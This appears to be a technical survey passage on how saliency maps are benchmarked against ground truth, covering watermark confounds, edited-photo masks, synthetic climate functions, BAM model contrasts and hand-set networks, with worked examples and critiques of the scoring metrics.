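Results from separate papers are hard to compare when each uses its own models, settings and selection of methods. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype of a public platform for such comparisons, which is planned to run on the servers of Germany's national metrology institute. A researcher downloads training data and a trained model, then submits code for a saliency method. The platform runs the code on private test images, calculates the same three scores as XAI-TRIS and adds them to a leaderboard. At the time of the paper, the developers had tried the platform only on XAI-TRIS and planned to add the lesion scans and the linear images.

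Fixing the model and the test images removes two common reasons for conflicting results. Keeping the test images private gives less protection, because anyone can use the public XAI-TRIS code to generate new images with their correct maps and tune a method on them. In three of the four tasks, the correct map is the same for every image, so a program that ignored the model and always returned the same picture of a T and an L would get a perfect score.

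## Watermarks and edited images: does the map reflect the model?

A map can highlight a planted shape without reflecting the model at all, since even an edge filter can highlight a conspicuous shape. To see how much of a map comes from the model, researchers can keep the picture the same and change what the model has learned. Clark and colleagues did this in February 2026 with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs.

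Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported a well-known success for saliency maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They applied LRP to a classifier that separated horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared more often in one class than in the other, so they concluded that LRP had exposed a shortcut. But nobody had checked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier didn't rely on it.

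### Three kinds of training

Clark and colleagues took 9,600 pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions of the data set. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a pale, translucent logo near the top, so the logo helps to predict the class. In the balanced version, half of each class has the logo, so it is unrelated to the class but may act as a suppressor. The third version has no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random starts for each of five splits of the data.

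The table shows how well the networks classified new pictures. AUROC here is the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded models clearly use the shortcut. They do worst on the balanced test, where half of the pictures, cats and dogs alike, have a watermark that raises their "dog" score and so disrupts the ranking. If no picture has a watermark, all the scores drop by roughly the same amount and the ranking changes less.

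To score the maps, Clark and colleagues define the relative importance on the watermark as the average absolute importance of the 1,983 pixels under the logo, divided by the average over all 16,384 pixels. A value of 1 means the logo's pixels get as much importance as the average pixel. The logo covers 12% of the picture, so a value of 2 means it gets 24% of the total importance. The maximum is 8.3, when all the importance is on the logo. They computed the score on every test picture both with and without the watermark.

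They set out several rival hypotheses beforehand:

- **Informativeness:** a map marks the watermark because it predicts the class, so the score should be high only for confounded models.
- **Suppression:** a map also marks the watermark if the model uses it to correct other pixels, so balanced models should score well above models trained without watermarks.
- **Novelty:** a map marks whatever the model has not seen before, so the score should be high only for models trained without watermarks.
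- **Visual salience:** a map marks bright or sharp-edged parts of the picture, so the score should be high on every watermarked picture and training should matter little.

A fifth possibility was that none of these explains the scores, or that several do together.

### High scores after every kind of training

The methods were Integrated Gradients, DeConvNet, two variants of LRP, and Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP values from gradients. LRP-ε adds a small stabilizing constant to the basic rule, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions differently. The table gives the average score on watermarked cats. The scores on dogs were mostly a little lower.

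| Map | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeConvNet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| The picture itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

On the same cats without a watermark, the saliency methods scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Adding the watermark raised the score for every method and every kind of training, as the salience hypothesis predicts. After balanced training, most methods scored about as high as the edge filter.

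Clark and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the score each factor explains. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% (DeConvNet) and 67% (LRP-ε). The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. Watermarks in random positions gave similar results. They conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, and that the methods can barely distinguish an informative watermark from an uninformative one.

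### How much the maps depend on training

The 3% figure makes the effect of training look smaller than it is, because the calculation includes the pictures without watermarks. Imagine a method that always scores 1 on those pictures. On watermarked pictures it always scores 2 after confounded training and 1.7 after balanced training. One watermarked picture would then be enough to tell the two kinds of model apart. But the average scores for the two kinds of training are 1.5 and 1.35, so training explains

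0.075²/0.192 = 3%

of the total variance, 0.192. The presence of the watermark explains 94%, and the remaining 3% belongs to the combination of the two. So a share of 3% is compatible with a map that separates the models perfectly.

The real maps are much noisier than this. The scores for watermarked cats have a standard deviation of about 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.35 for LRP-αβ, calculated from the published standard errors. The mean scores under confounded and balanced training differ by 0.17 and 0.34, respectively. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random picture scored with the confounded models gets a higher score than a random picture scored with the balanced models about 69% of the time for Integrated Gradients and 75% for LRP-αβ. That is more than "almost no ability", although each score is an average over five networks, which makes the difference easier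 to see.

This doesn't help someone who has only one model and wants to know whether it uses a shortcut. A score of 1.9 means little unless they know that a harmless watermark would have scored 1.7. A watermark highlighted in a heat map is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it to predict the class, so the study undermines the inference that Lapuschkin and colleagues drew.

The stronger conclusion, that the maps are largely independent of the model, is harder to defend. Training matters more when the comparison includes models trained without watermarks. Across all three kinds of training, it explains 8% to 31% of the variation. Between balanced training and training without watermarks, it explains up to 33%, for DeConvNet. The score of LRP-αβ rises from 1.77 to 3.18 on the same pictures, which would be impossible if its maps did not depend on the model at all.

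Models trained without watermarks also have the highest scores for every method. Clark and colleagues treat these scores as evidence for salience, since the models never learned anything about watermarks. But the models' AUROC drops from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the watermark does affect their output. The larger drop on the confounded test, where most of the watermarked pictures are dogs, suggests that the watermark shifts their output toward cat. A map that marks the watermark may therefore describe these models correctly, but it would still fail the statistical association property, because the watermark had no relation to the class in training.

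The balanced models provide better evidence for salience. Their AUROC is nearly the same on all three tests, so they seem to have learned to handle the watermark, yet their maps still give it 1.2 to 1.8 times the average importance. This is not conclusive, because a model that subtracts the watermark from the fur underneath must detect it first. A more direct test would compare a model's output on the two copies of each picture and check whether the maps mark the watermark most strongly for the pictures whose output changes most.

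One of the predictions for the informativeness hypothesis is also debatable. If the logo always appears in the same place, its absence is as informative as its presence, so Clark and colleagues expected confounded models to give that place a high score even in pictures without the logo. The scores there were low, close to 1. But suppose a model adds 2 to the "dog" score if it detects the logo and otherwise adds nothing. In a picture without the logo, the detector contributes nothing to the output, so a method that divides the output among the pixels has nothing to assign to that place. A faithful map should therefore give it a low score.

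The score uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence for "cat". The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a confounded model and may count as evidence for "cat" in a model trained without watermarks, a difference that signed maps could show. Clark and colleagues also used each method's default settings, arguing that tuning requires known answers that users don't have, and they tested one small architecture with three convolutional layers. They didn't control the cats and dogs in the images, which may have received as much importance as the watermark or more.

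### Reversing the color scale

The watermark is both bright and sharp-edged. To separate the two properties, Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that 1 means black and 0 means white, which gives the watermark low values instead of high ones. They then trained new models, which were as accurate as the old ones. The pictures contain the same information as before, and the edge filter gives the same result because it depends only on the size of the differences between neighboring pixels.

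With this encoding, adding the watermark lowered the scores of Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε after every kind of training. It also lowered the Integrated Gradients score, except after training without watermarks, when no shift was visible. DeConvNet and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, as the edge filter does.

A linear model with two pixels shows how the encoding can have this effect. Let the pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.1, and let both weights be 2. The output is

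2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.8 + 0.2 = 2,

and a method that multiplies weights by pixel values gives the bright pixel nine times the importance of the dark one. After the reversal, the pixel values are 0.1 and 0.9. The same model now has weights of −2 and a constant of 4:

4 − 2 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9 = 4 − 0.2 − 1.8 = 2.

The output is the same for every picture, but the dark pixel now has nine times the importance of the bright one. This happens with Integrated Gradients because its baseline is zero, which is a black picture in the first encoding and a white one in the second. A pale watermark differs a lot from black but little from white. Each map correctly divides up the difference between the picture and its own baseline, but neither map shows what would happen without the watermark. The natural baseline for that is the same picture with the watermark removed.

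In the paper's second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation channels. Ordinary pictures had an average lightness of 1/2, darkened ones 1/3 and brightened ones 2/3. In the confounded version, half of the animals were darkened and half of the vehicles were brightened. In the balanced version, a quarter of each class was darkened and a quarter was brightened. The shortcut was even stronger than with the watermarks, and the confounded model's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures.

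The score for this study is the importance of the lightness channel divided by the average importance of the three channels, so it ranges from 0 to 3. For every method except DeConvNet, brightened pictures scored higher than ordinary ones and darkened pictures scored lower, regardless of how the model was trained. If importance is a weight times a pixel value, this is nearly automatic, because with fixed weights, raising the average lightness from 1/2 to 2/3 raises that channel's importance by a third.

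Training still had some effect, because the differences between dark, ordinary and bright pictures were larger for confounded models, especially with LRP-αβ. DeConvNet came closest to reflecting the model. In confounded models it gave lightness slightly more importance on dark and bright pictures, whose lightness reveals the class, and in the other models it showed no noticeable difference. However, DeConvNet also marked the watermark after every kind of training, so this result is not a general argument for using it.

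### Edited photographs with a known region

In the watermark study, it is unknown how much importance the logo should receive. A July 2026 study of fake product photographs has a more definite target. The researchers trained detectors to recognize AI-made pictures in online marketplace reviews, which buyers may use to claim refunds. They also assembled 368 photographs in which an image generator had altered or inserted something in one region, each with a mask of that region.

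The researchers compared 18 maps, three of which don't use the detector: random values, a smooth bump in the center of the picture, and an edge filter. The others included occlusion, which blurs one patch at a time and records how far the detector's score falls, and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of a transformer's layers. Another, Grad-CAM++, is a version of Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients and adds them up. The researchers' own "region ensemble" combines three maps over superpixels.

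Three scores compare a map with the mask. Average precision takes, for each edited pixel, the share of edited pixels among all those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. In the six-pixel map used earlier, the two correct pixels rank first and third, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. The pointing game uses only the highest-ranked pixel and counts a hit if it lies in the marked region, as it does here. A method's pointing game score is the share of pictures with a hit. The third score is the importance mass accuracy described earlier.

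For a fourth score, which doesn't use the mask, the researchers blurred the picture step by step in the order given by the map, averaged the drop in the detector's score, and subtracted the average drop for a random order. The table shows some of the results for 200 edited photographs.

| Map | Average precision | Mass accuracy | Pointing game | Blurring, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
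| Random values | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Center bump | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| Edge filter | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.65 | +0.02 |
| Occlusion | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.61 | +0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.42 | +0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | +0.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Region ensemble | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.44 | +0.16 |

In the blurring test, 12 of the 17 non-random maps were reliably better than a random order. The center bump, the edge filter and Grad-CAM++ were not. On 60 entirely AI-made pictures, eight maps were reliably better.

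Results were much worse with an earlier detector, for which no map was reliably better than random on edited photographs. That detector classified 96 of the 100 test photographs as real, so its output was almost constant and there was little for the maps to explain. Both tests used the same maps and protocol, so a poor score in a removal test can be due to the model rather than the maps.

The masks give a rather different ranking. Among the methods that produced a usable map for all 200 pictures, the edge filter scored highest in the pointing game. One other method scored higher, at 0.80, but only five of its maps had any positive importance to score. The region ensemble and the center bump had nearly the same average precision. Occlusion had the highest mass accuracy and did very well in the blurring test, but its average precision was much lower than the center bump's.

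Part of this disagreement arises because the mask records where someone asked for an edit, while the detector may respond to something else. The image generators also changed pixels outside the mask. In the median picture, 17.5% of the changed area was outside the mask, and in 37 of the 368 pictures more of the change was outside than inside. The median was 34.5% for one generator and 0.2% for another.

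A detector may rely on a feature that isn't confined to one part of the picture. The real photographs came in one file format and the synthetic ones in another, and the researchers' first detector had largely learned to recognize the format. Its area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures, was 0.9999. After the researchers converted the synthetic pictures to the format of the real ones, the area fell to 0.7254. Unlike the watermark on a dog, the file format leaves traces throughout the picture, so no marked region could be the correct map for such a detector. The researchers eventually passed both classes through the same final encoding, which removed much of the problem but not all.

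### Choosing the control map

If edits are often in the center, a map that always points there can do well without using the detector or the photograph. In this test, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 42% for attention rollout and 8% for random values. A comparison with random values can only show that a map is better than having no idea where the edits are. The fair comparison is therefore with the best map that doesn't use the model, and finding it may require trying several.

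The best control depends on the pictures and the score. The center bump led on average precision, and the edge filter led on the pointing game. In the blurring test on entirely AI-made pictures, the center bump did reliably worse than random values, which were therefore the harder control to beat. The edge filter's success fits the warning by Clark and colleagues that conspicuous planted answers, such as artificial lesions, may inflate a method's score.

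Even the random map may be a weaker baseline than it should be. The edits covered about 17% of the area it was scored on, so a peak placed at random should hit an edit about 17% of the time, but the random map scored only 8%. The researchers generated it with a fixed seed, which probably put the peak in the same place in every picture, where edits were rare. The low score made the random map easier for every other method to beat.

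A map that scores lower than the center bump can still contain useful information. Suppose six of ten edits cover the center, so the center bump scores 0.6. A method that finds only five edits scores 0.5, but if four of those are off-center, it finds every edit that the center bump misses. It therefore helps to report results separately by edit size or position. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the region ensemble had an average precision of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the center bump. On the eight with the largest edits, the ensemble had 0.74 and the center bump 0.93. Large edits nearly always include the center, so the overall result depends heavily on how many of them the test set contains.

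The overall result also depends on how missed photographs are counted. The detector recognized only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as AI-made. When the researchers gave every missed photograph a score of zero, average precision fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for the region ensemble and from 0.46 to 0.18 for the center bump. The higher scores describe the maps alone, while the lower ones describe what a moderator would get from the detector and map together.

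A mistake in drawing the maps mattered more than most differences between methods. The detector receives only a square crop from the middle of each photograph, but the first evaluation stretched the map over the whole frame. With the earlier detector, correcting this raised the region ensemble's pointing score from 0.36 to 0.53, while the center bump's score stayed at 0.58.

### Objects and spread-out evidence

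Maps often do better when the evidence is a compact object. The edited-image researchers cite a contrary result from object recognition. In *A comparative evaluation of explainability techniques for image data*, Skliarov and colleagues (2025) found that several methods beat a random baseline, even after correcting for the number of comparisons.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on pictures of hand signs. The study removed pixels in the order given by the Grad-CAM map and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where a lower value means confidence fell faster. The area was 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a random order. When the study instead restored pixels to a blurred picture, where a higher value is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.888 and the random order 0.605.

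On diseased leaves, the two tests gave opposite results. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports removal scores of 0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.340 for Grad-CAM++, both clearly worse than the 0.225 of a random order. In the restoration test, the maps were slightly better than random, at 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902. The paper's explanation is that signs of disease are spread over the whole leaf, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. That is plausible, but a random order removes scattered pixels rather than a compact region, so it damages the texture everywhere at once. A better control would remove an equally compact region from another part of the leaf.

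A saliency map may also fail to beat a random map because the test is flawed. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that common removal scores often fail to distinguish saliency maps from random ones, and attributes this partly to altered images being unlike the training data. A map that fails the comparison may therefore still be informative, and beating the random control can mean little if that control is too weak.

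The pointing game in *StoneXAI-Net*, a study of kidney stones in CT scans, has this second problem. With a tolerance of 15 pixels, a consensus of several maps scored 0.85, Grad-CAM scored 0.20 and a random map scored 0.03. The consensus map therefore finds stones far more often than chance. But kidney stones are dense and usually appear as bright spots on a CT scan, so a map of the brightest pixels inside the kidneys might find many of them without any classifier. Because the random map was the only control, we can't tell how much of the 0.85 comes from the model.

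## Models whose use of each feature is known

A map can mark a kidney stone or a watermark as important without describing what the model computed. To test whether a map describes the computation, researchers need a model whose use of each feature they already know. They can try to train a network to use particular features, or they can set a network's weights by hand. In both cases they judge the map by what the model uses, whereas tests with planted patterns judge it by the signal in the data. A suppressor variable that the model uses therefore counts as important.

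### A sum of known functions

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (*Environmental Data Science*, June 2022), built an artificial climate. Each of its million samples is a world map of sea surface temperature anomalies, meaning deviations from the normal value for the season, at 458 grid points. They drew the anomalies from a normal distribution with the same correlations between places as real monthly observations. The target, which stands for the climate of some region, is a sum of one function per grid point:

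F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function consists of straight segments with random slopes and equals zero when the anomaly is zero. F never combines values from different grid points, so point i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a map without anomalies.

Suppose one of these functions has a slope of 2 up to an anomaly of 1 and a slope of 0.5 after that. An anomaly of 3 then contributes 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The gradient there is 0.5, so multiplying it by the input gives only 1.5. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies the input by the average slope from 0 to 3, which is 1, and so gives the correct value of 3. Occlusion, which here sets one grid point to zero, also gives 3.

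Mamalakis and colleagues trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 samples and tested it on the other 100,000. It explained slightly more than 99% of the variance of the target, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They scored each saliency map by its Pearson correlation with the true contributions, computed across the grid points of one sample. (The score ρ also uses a correlation, but one between a neuron's output and a residual.)

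### What the correlation rewards

Let the true contributions of four features be (2, −1, 0, 0). To compare them with a map, subtract the mean from each list, multiply matching entries, add the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The true contributions have a mean of 0.25, so they become (1.75, −1.25, −0.25, −0.25), with a sum of squares of 4.75. Their absolute values, (2, 1, 0, 0), become (1.25, 0.25, −0.75, −0.75), with a sum of squares of 2.75. The products add up to 2.25, so the correlation is

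2.25/√(4.75 × 2.75) = 0.62.

Other maps score as follows:

| Map | Correlation with (2, −1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0, 0), the exact answer | 1 |
| (4, −2, 0, 0), doubled | 1 |
| (3, 0, 1, 1), with 1 added to every entry | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0), without the negative contribution | 0.93 |
| (2, 1, 0, 0), absolute values | 0.62 |
| (−2, 1, 0, 0), signs reversed | −1 |

The correlation ignores scale, which is convenient because different methods return values of very different sizes. It also ignores any added constant, which is harder to justify. The map (3, 0, 1, 1) gets a perfect score even though it assigns no importance to a feature that lowered the output and some importance to two features that had no effect. A wrong sign also lowers the correlation much more than an omission does. A map that leaves out the negative contribution scores 0.93, while one that includes it at the right size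 but with the wrong sign scores 0.62.

The gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, both had an average correlation of almost zero in the climate test. They may still have described the network correctly. If two grid points both have a gradient of 1, and one is warmer than usual by 1 and the other colder by 1, their contributions are 1 and −1. Anomalies are as often negative as positive, so gradients and contributions are nearly uncorrelated even if every gradient is exactly right. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore treat the gradient as a measure of how sensitive the output is to each point, rather than how much each point contributes.

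Integrated Gradients, occlusion, the basic rule of LRP, and the gradient times the input all averaged about 0.8. The variant of LRP that passes back only positive contributions gave every grid point the same sign as the prediction and also marked regions whose true contribution had the opposite sign. Its maps agreed better with the absolute values of the true contributions than with the positive ones alone, and in one sample the correlation with the absolute values was 0.58.

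### Whether the network learned the function

These scores compare a map of the network with the contributions in F, so they are fair only if the network and F work in the same way. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million samples to make the two as similar as possible, but warn that some difference always remains.

The difference seems to be large. Occlusion returns the exact contributions for any sum of single-point functions, as the example with two slopes illustrates, so it would have scored 1 if the network had learned F perfectly. It averaged 0.8, and the shortfall must come from the network. Multiplying the linear regression's weights by the input also gives its exact contributions, apart from a constant term. These maps had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the supposed ground truth, because the regression approximates F poorly.

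When features are correlated, a network can explain 99% of the variance in the target and still use the features differently from F. Suppose that two neighboring grid points, x₁ and x₂, each have variance 1, that their correlation is 0.98, and that the target is x₁. A model that outputs the average of the two makes an error of (x₁ − x₂)/2, whose variance is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98)/4 = 0.01. The model explains 99% of the target's variance, but it gives half of the weight to x₂, which F does not use.

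In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (2025), Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues generated data sets with increasingly strong correlations between features and trained several networks on each. Strong correlation could make the attribution maps of different networks vary much more. Their analysis suggests this happened mainly because the networks had learned different patterns for the same task. Disagreement between the maps of several trained networks can therefore serve as a warning on real data, where no ground truth exists.

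They also found that the maps varied much less, and agreed better with the ground truth, when they attributed the output to patches of grid points instead of single points, although this makes the maps coarser. In the example above, the two models divide the weight between neighbors differently, but the combined contribution of the pair, x₁ in one model and (x₁ + x₂)/2 in the other, is almost the same.

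### Circles, squares and a shifted scale

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, repeated the exercise with a convolutional network. The inputs are 65 × 65 pixel images of circle and square outlines, with a value of 1 on the outlines and 0 elsewhere. The network was trained on 450,000 images to decide which shape covers more pixels, and it was right on slightly more than 99% of the test images. With a blank image as the baseline, the ground truth for the class "circles" is positive on every circle pixel and negative on every square pixel.

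The table compares the two studies. The climate figures are averages over the test samples, except for the positive-only rule's, which is the single-sample figure given above. The shape figures come from a few worked examples.

| Method | Climate data | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LRP (basic rule) | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.8 | not tested |
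| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | not tested | 0.4 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.58, absolute values | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, composite | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values layer by layer. The composite version of LRP uses the basic rule in the dense layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, which keeps the signs and gives a smooth map. PatternAttribution found the shapes but gave positive importance to those that counted against the predicted class.

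The composite rule's lead is less certain than it appears from the scores. The ground truth spreads importance over the whole outline, but a network could recognize a square from its corners. If it does, a map that correctly marks only the corners would score worse than a smooth map, which will match the ground truth either way.

A further experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues doesn't depend on this assumption. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the shapes had a value of 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to keep every prediction the same. The maps from the gradient, Deep SHAP and PatternAttribution changed little. Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and most versions of LRP now gave the bodies of the shapes no importance, because these methods assign none to a pixel with a value of 0.

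The baseline causes the error in Integrated Gradients, as it did with the reversed color scale in the watermark study. If the baseline moved to −1 along with the background, the map would match the original. Converting climate data from degrees Celsius to kelvins changes the data in the same way, and the choice of unit should not affect which regions seem to matter.

### Pairs of models and pairs of images

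It is easier to know which of two models relies more on a feature than to know exactly how much either relies on it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark called BAM on this idea. They made 100,000 images by cutting out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasting them into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene. They then trained two networks on these images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

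The pasted dog should matter a great deal to the object network and very little to the scene network. Yang and Kim checked this by removing the objects. The object network's accuracy fell to chance, about 10%, while the scene network became slightly more accurate.

All three scores are computed from the average importance of the pixels in the object's region, on a map scaled from 0 to 1.

The model contrast score is the average importance of the region in the object network minus its average importance in the scene network. If a method gives the dog 0.60 in the object network and 0.25 in the scene network, the score is 0.35. An edge filter scores zero because its output depends only on the image, which is the same for both networks.

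The input dependence rate uses the scene network alone. It is the share of correctly classified images in which the dog gets less importance than the scenery it covers gets in the original photograph. If the dog gets 0.25 and the scenery behind it 0.30, the image counts as a success. Random regions count as successes about half the time.

The input independence rate tests whether a saliency map stays nearly the same when a visible change to the image doesn't affect the network's output. An optimization procedure adjusts the pixels of a dog picture until adding it to a photograph hardly changes any of the network's class scores. In one example, the total size of the change was 0.2, compared with 31.9 for the scores themselves. The rate is the share of images in which adding this dog changes the average importance of the region it covers by less than 10%, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.32 counts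 but a rise to 0.36 doesn't.

A method that returned the same uniform map for every input would get 100% on the last score but zero for both contrast and input dependence rate, so the scores have to be read together. Grad-CAM did well on all three. The plain gradient did well on both input scores but had low contrast between models. Guided BackProp's maps changed little between models and kept showing the dog's edges. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the functionless dog much more importance in over 80% of the images. Methods that multiply by the input are especially prone to this error because the dog is highly visible in the input. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a direction for a named concept instead of producing a map, had the highest contrast.

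Yang and Kim also varied the dog's importance gradually. They trained ten scene networks, with dogs in all the images of one scene class, then two, and so on up to ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, removing the dog lowered it only from 95% to 93%. The contrast scores of TCAV and Grad-CAM followed this trend closely, while those of the other methods changed much less.

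Removing the dog from an image is a weak test of whether the network relied on it. A network trained only on bamboo forests with dogs may fail on one without a dog because the image is unfamiliar, even if it never relied on the dog. A correlation between dog and label doesn't show reliance either, because the scenery alone is enough to identify the class.

### Making a feature indispensable

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, close this gap by removing the link between the original images and their labels. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the new label is random, so nothing in the original image predicts it. They then alter the images according to the new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive image. A network that classifies new images accurately must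 have used the alteration.

The networks had to tell apart two species of bird, with 200 test images for each pair of species. A network that ignored the alteration would have less than a one in 10⁴³ chance of classifying at least 95% of the images correctly.

The correct region is every place where an alteration could occur, whether or not the image has one, because a missing watermark can be as informative as a visible one. Zhou and colleagues score a map by its importance mass accuracy, the share of the map's importance that falls inside this region.

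They used five alterations: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened center, a stripe with shifted colors and a stripe of random pixels. They trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. The share should have been close to 100% for all the networks they kept, but none of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a uniform map.

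SHAP's share also rose during training as the networks came to depend on the watermark. For most other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy. The methods usually marked a watermark better than its absence, so a map of a negative image could easily mislead someone about why the network made its prediction.

With r above 0.5, the photograph carries some information, and the right division of importance is a matter of definition. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values of accuracy. Take a perfect network and r = 0.8. Its accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.8 with the original content alone, and 1 with the alteration, with or without the rest. If the original content reaches its limit of 0.8, the two orders of adding the parts give

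alteration: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

original content: ½[(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

so the alteration should get at least 0.35/0.50 = 70% of the importance. Many maps fell outside this range, including most of the SHAP maps for alterations other than the watermark, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values.

A faithful map can have a share below 1, because a suppressor outside the region can contribute to high accuracy. Zhou and colleagues require a share of 1 because they reason that no feature outside the region can do so. In the two-microphone example, if the voice is the inserted signal and the first microphone is the region, the perfect model still gives the second microphone an equally large weight. Similarly, a network that has to decide whether someone darkened the center of a photograph can benefit from comparing the center with the border. A faithful map would then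 mark the border too and get a lower score. The method guarantees only that the network uses something inside the region, and the network may also use features outside it. Detecting a watermark requires less comparison with its surroundings, so the watermark results are the easiest to interpret.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight before combining them, classified these reviews with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3% over eleven training runs.

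Attention weights are therefore a poor guide to which words matter here. They may still describe the mechanism correctly, because the network processes each sentence in both directions before it assigns attention. The vector for "beer" may already contain information about the article in front of it.

Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone, did much better, and nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. However, when the articles matched the label in only half of each review, the models also selected articles from the other half, where the articles did not depend on the label. This problem was worse for the version trained by reinforcement learning.

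### Setting the weights by hand

Even if a task requires a network to use one feature, the network may use only part of it. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a data set of two images. One has a rectangle in the center and a smaller one near the edge, and the other has two round shapes. A trained network classified both images correctly, and still did so when it saw only the shapes near the edge, but it performed at chance level when it saw only the shapes in the center. Treating all the shapes as ground truth would therefore wrongly penalize a saliency map for omitting the central ones.

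Zhang and colleagues therefore set every weight themselves. Their main network names the most common color in an image by counting pixels. To recognize the number N, it combines two units that test whether a whole number x is greater than a threshold:

G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I_N(x) = ReLU(G_{N−1}(x) − G_N(x))

For N = 5, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, make a color detector:

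ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

This equals 1 only if all three values match. Convolutional layers add up the detections for each color, and in the final softmax step, a higher total for one color lowers the outputs for the others. Every pixel of the winning color therefore counts equally toward its output, every pixel of a rival color counts equally against it, and the background has no effect.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is again the importance mass accuracy, and recall is the average importance of the relevant pixels after scaling the values so that the largest is 1. The earlier six-pixel map, whose two relevant pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.3, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of (1 + 0.33)/2 = 0.67, so its F1 is 0.57. Zhang and colleagues fail a method if its score is below 0.5. This threshold is easy to reach when many pixels are relevant. For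 example, a uniform map of the same six pixels has a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 1, so it passes with an F1 of exactly 0.5.

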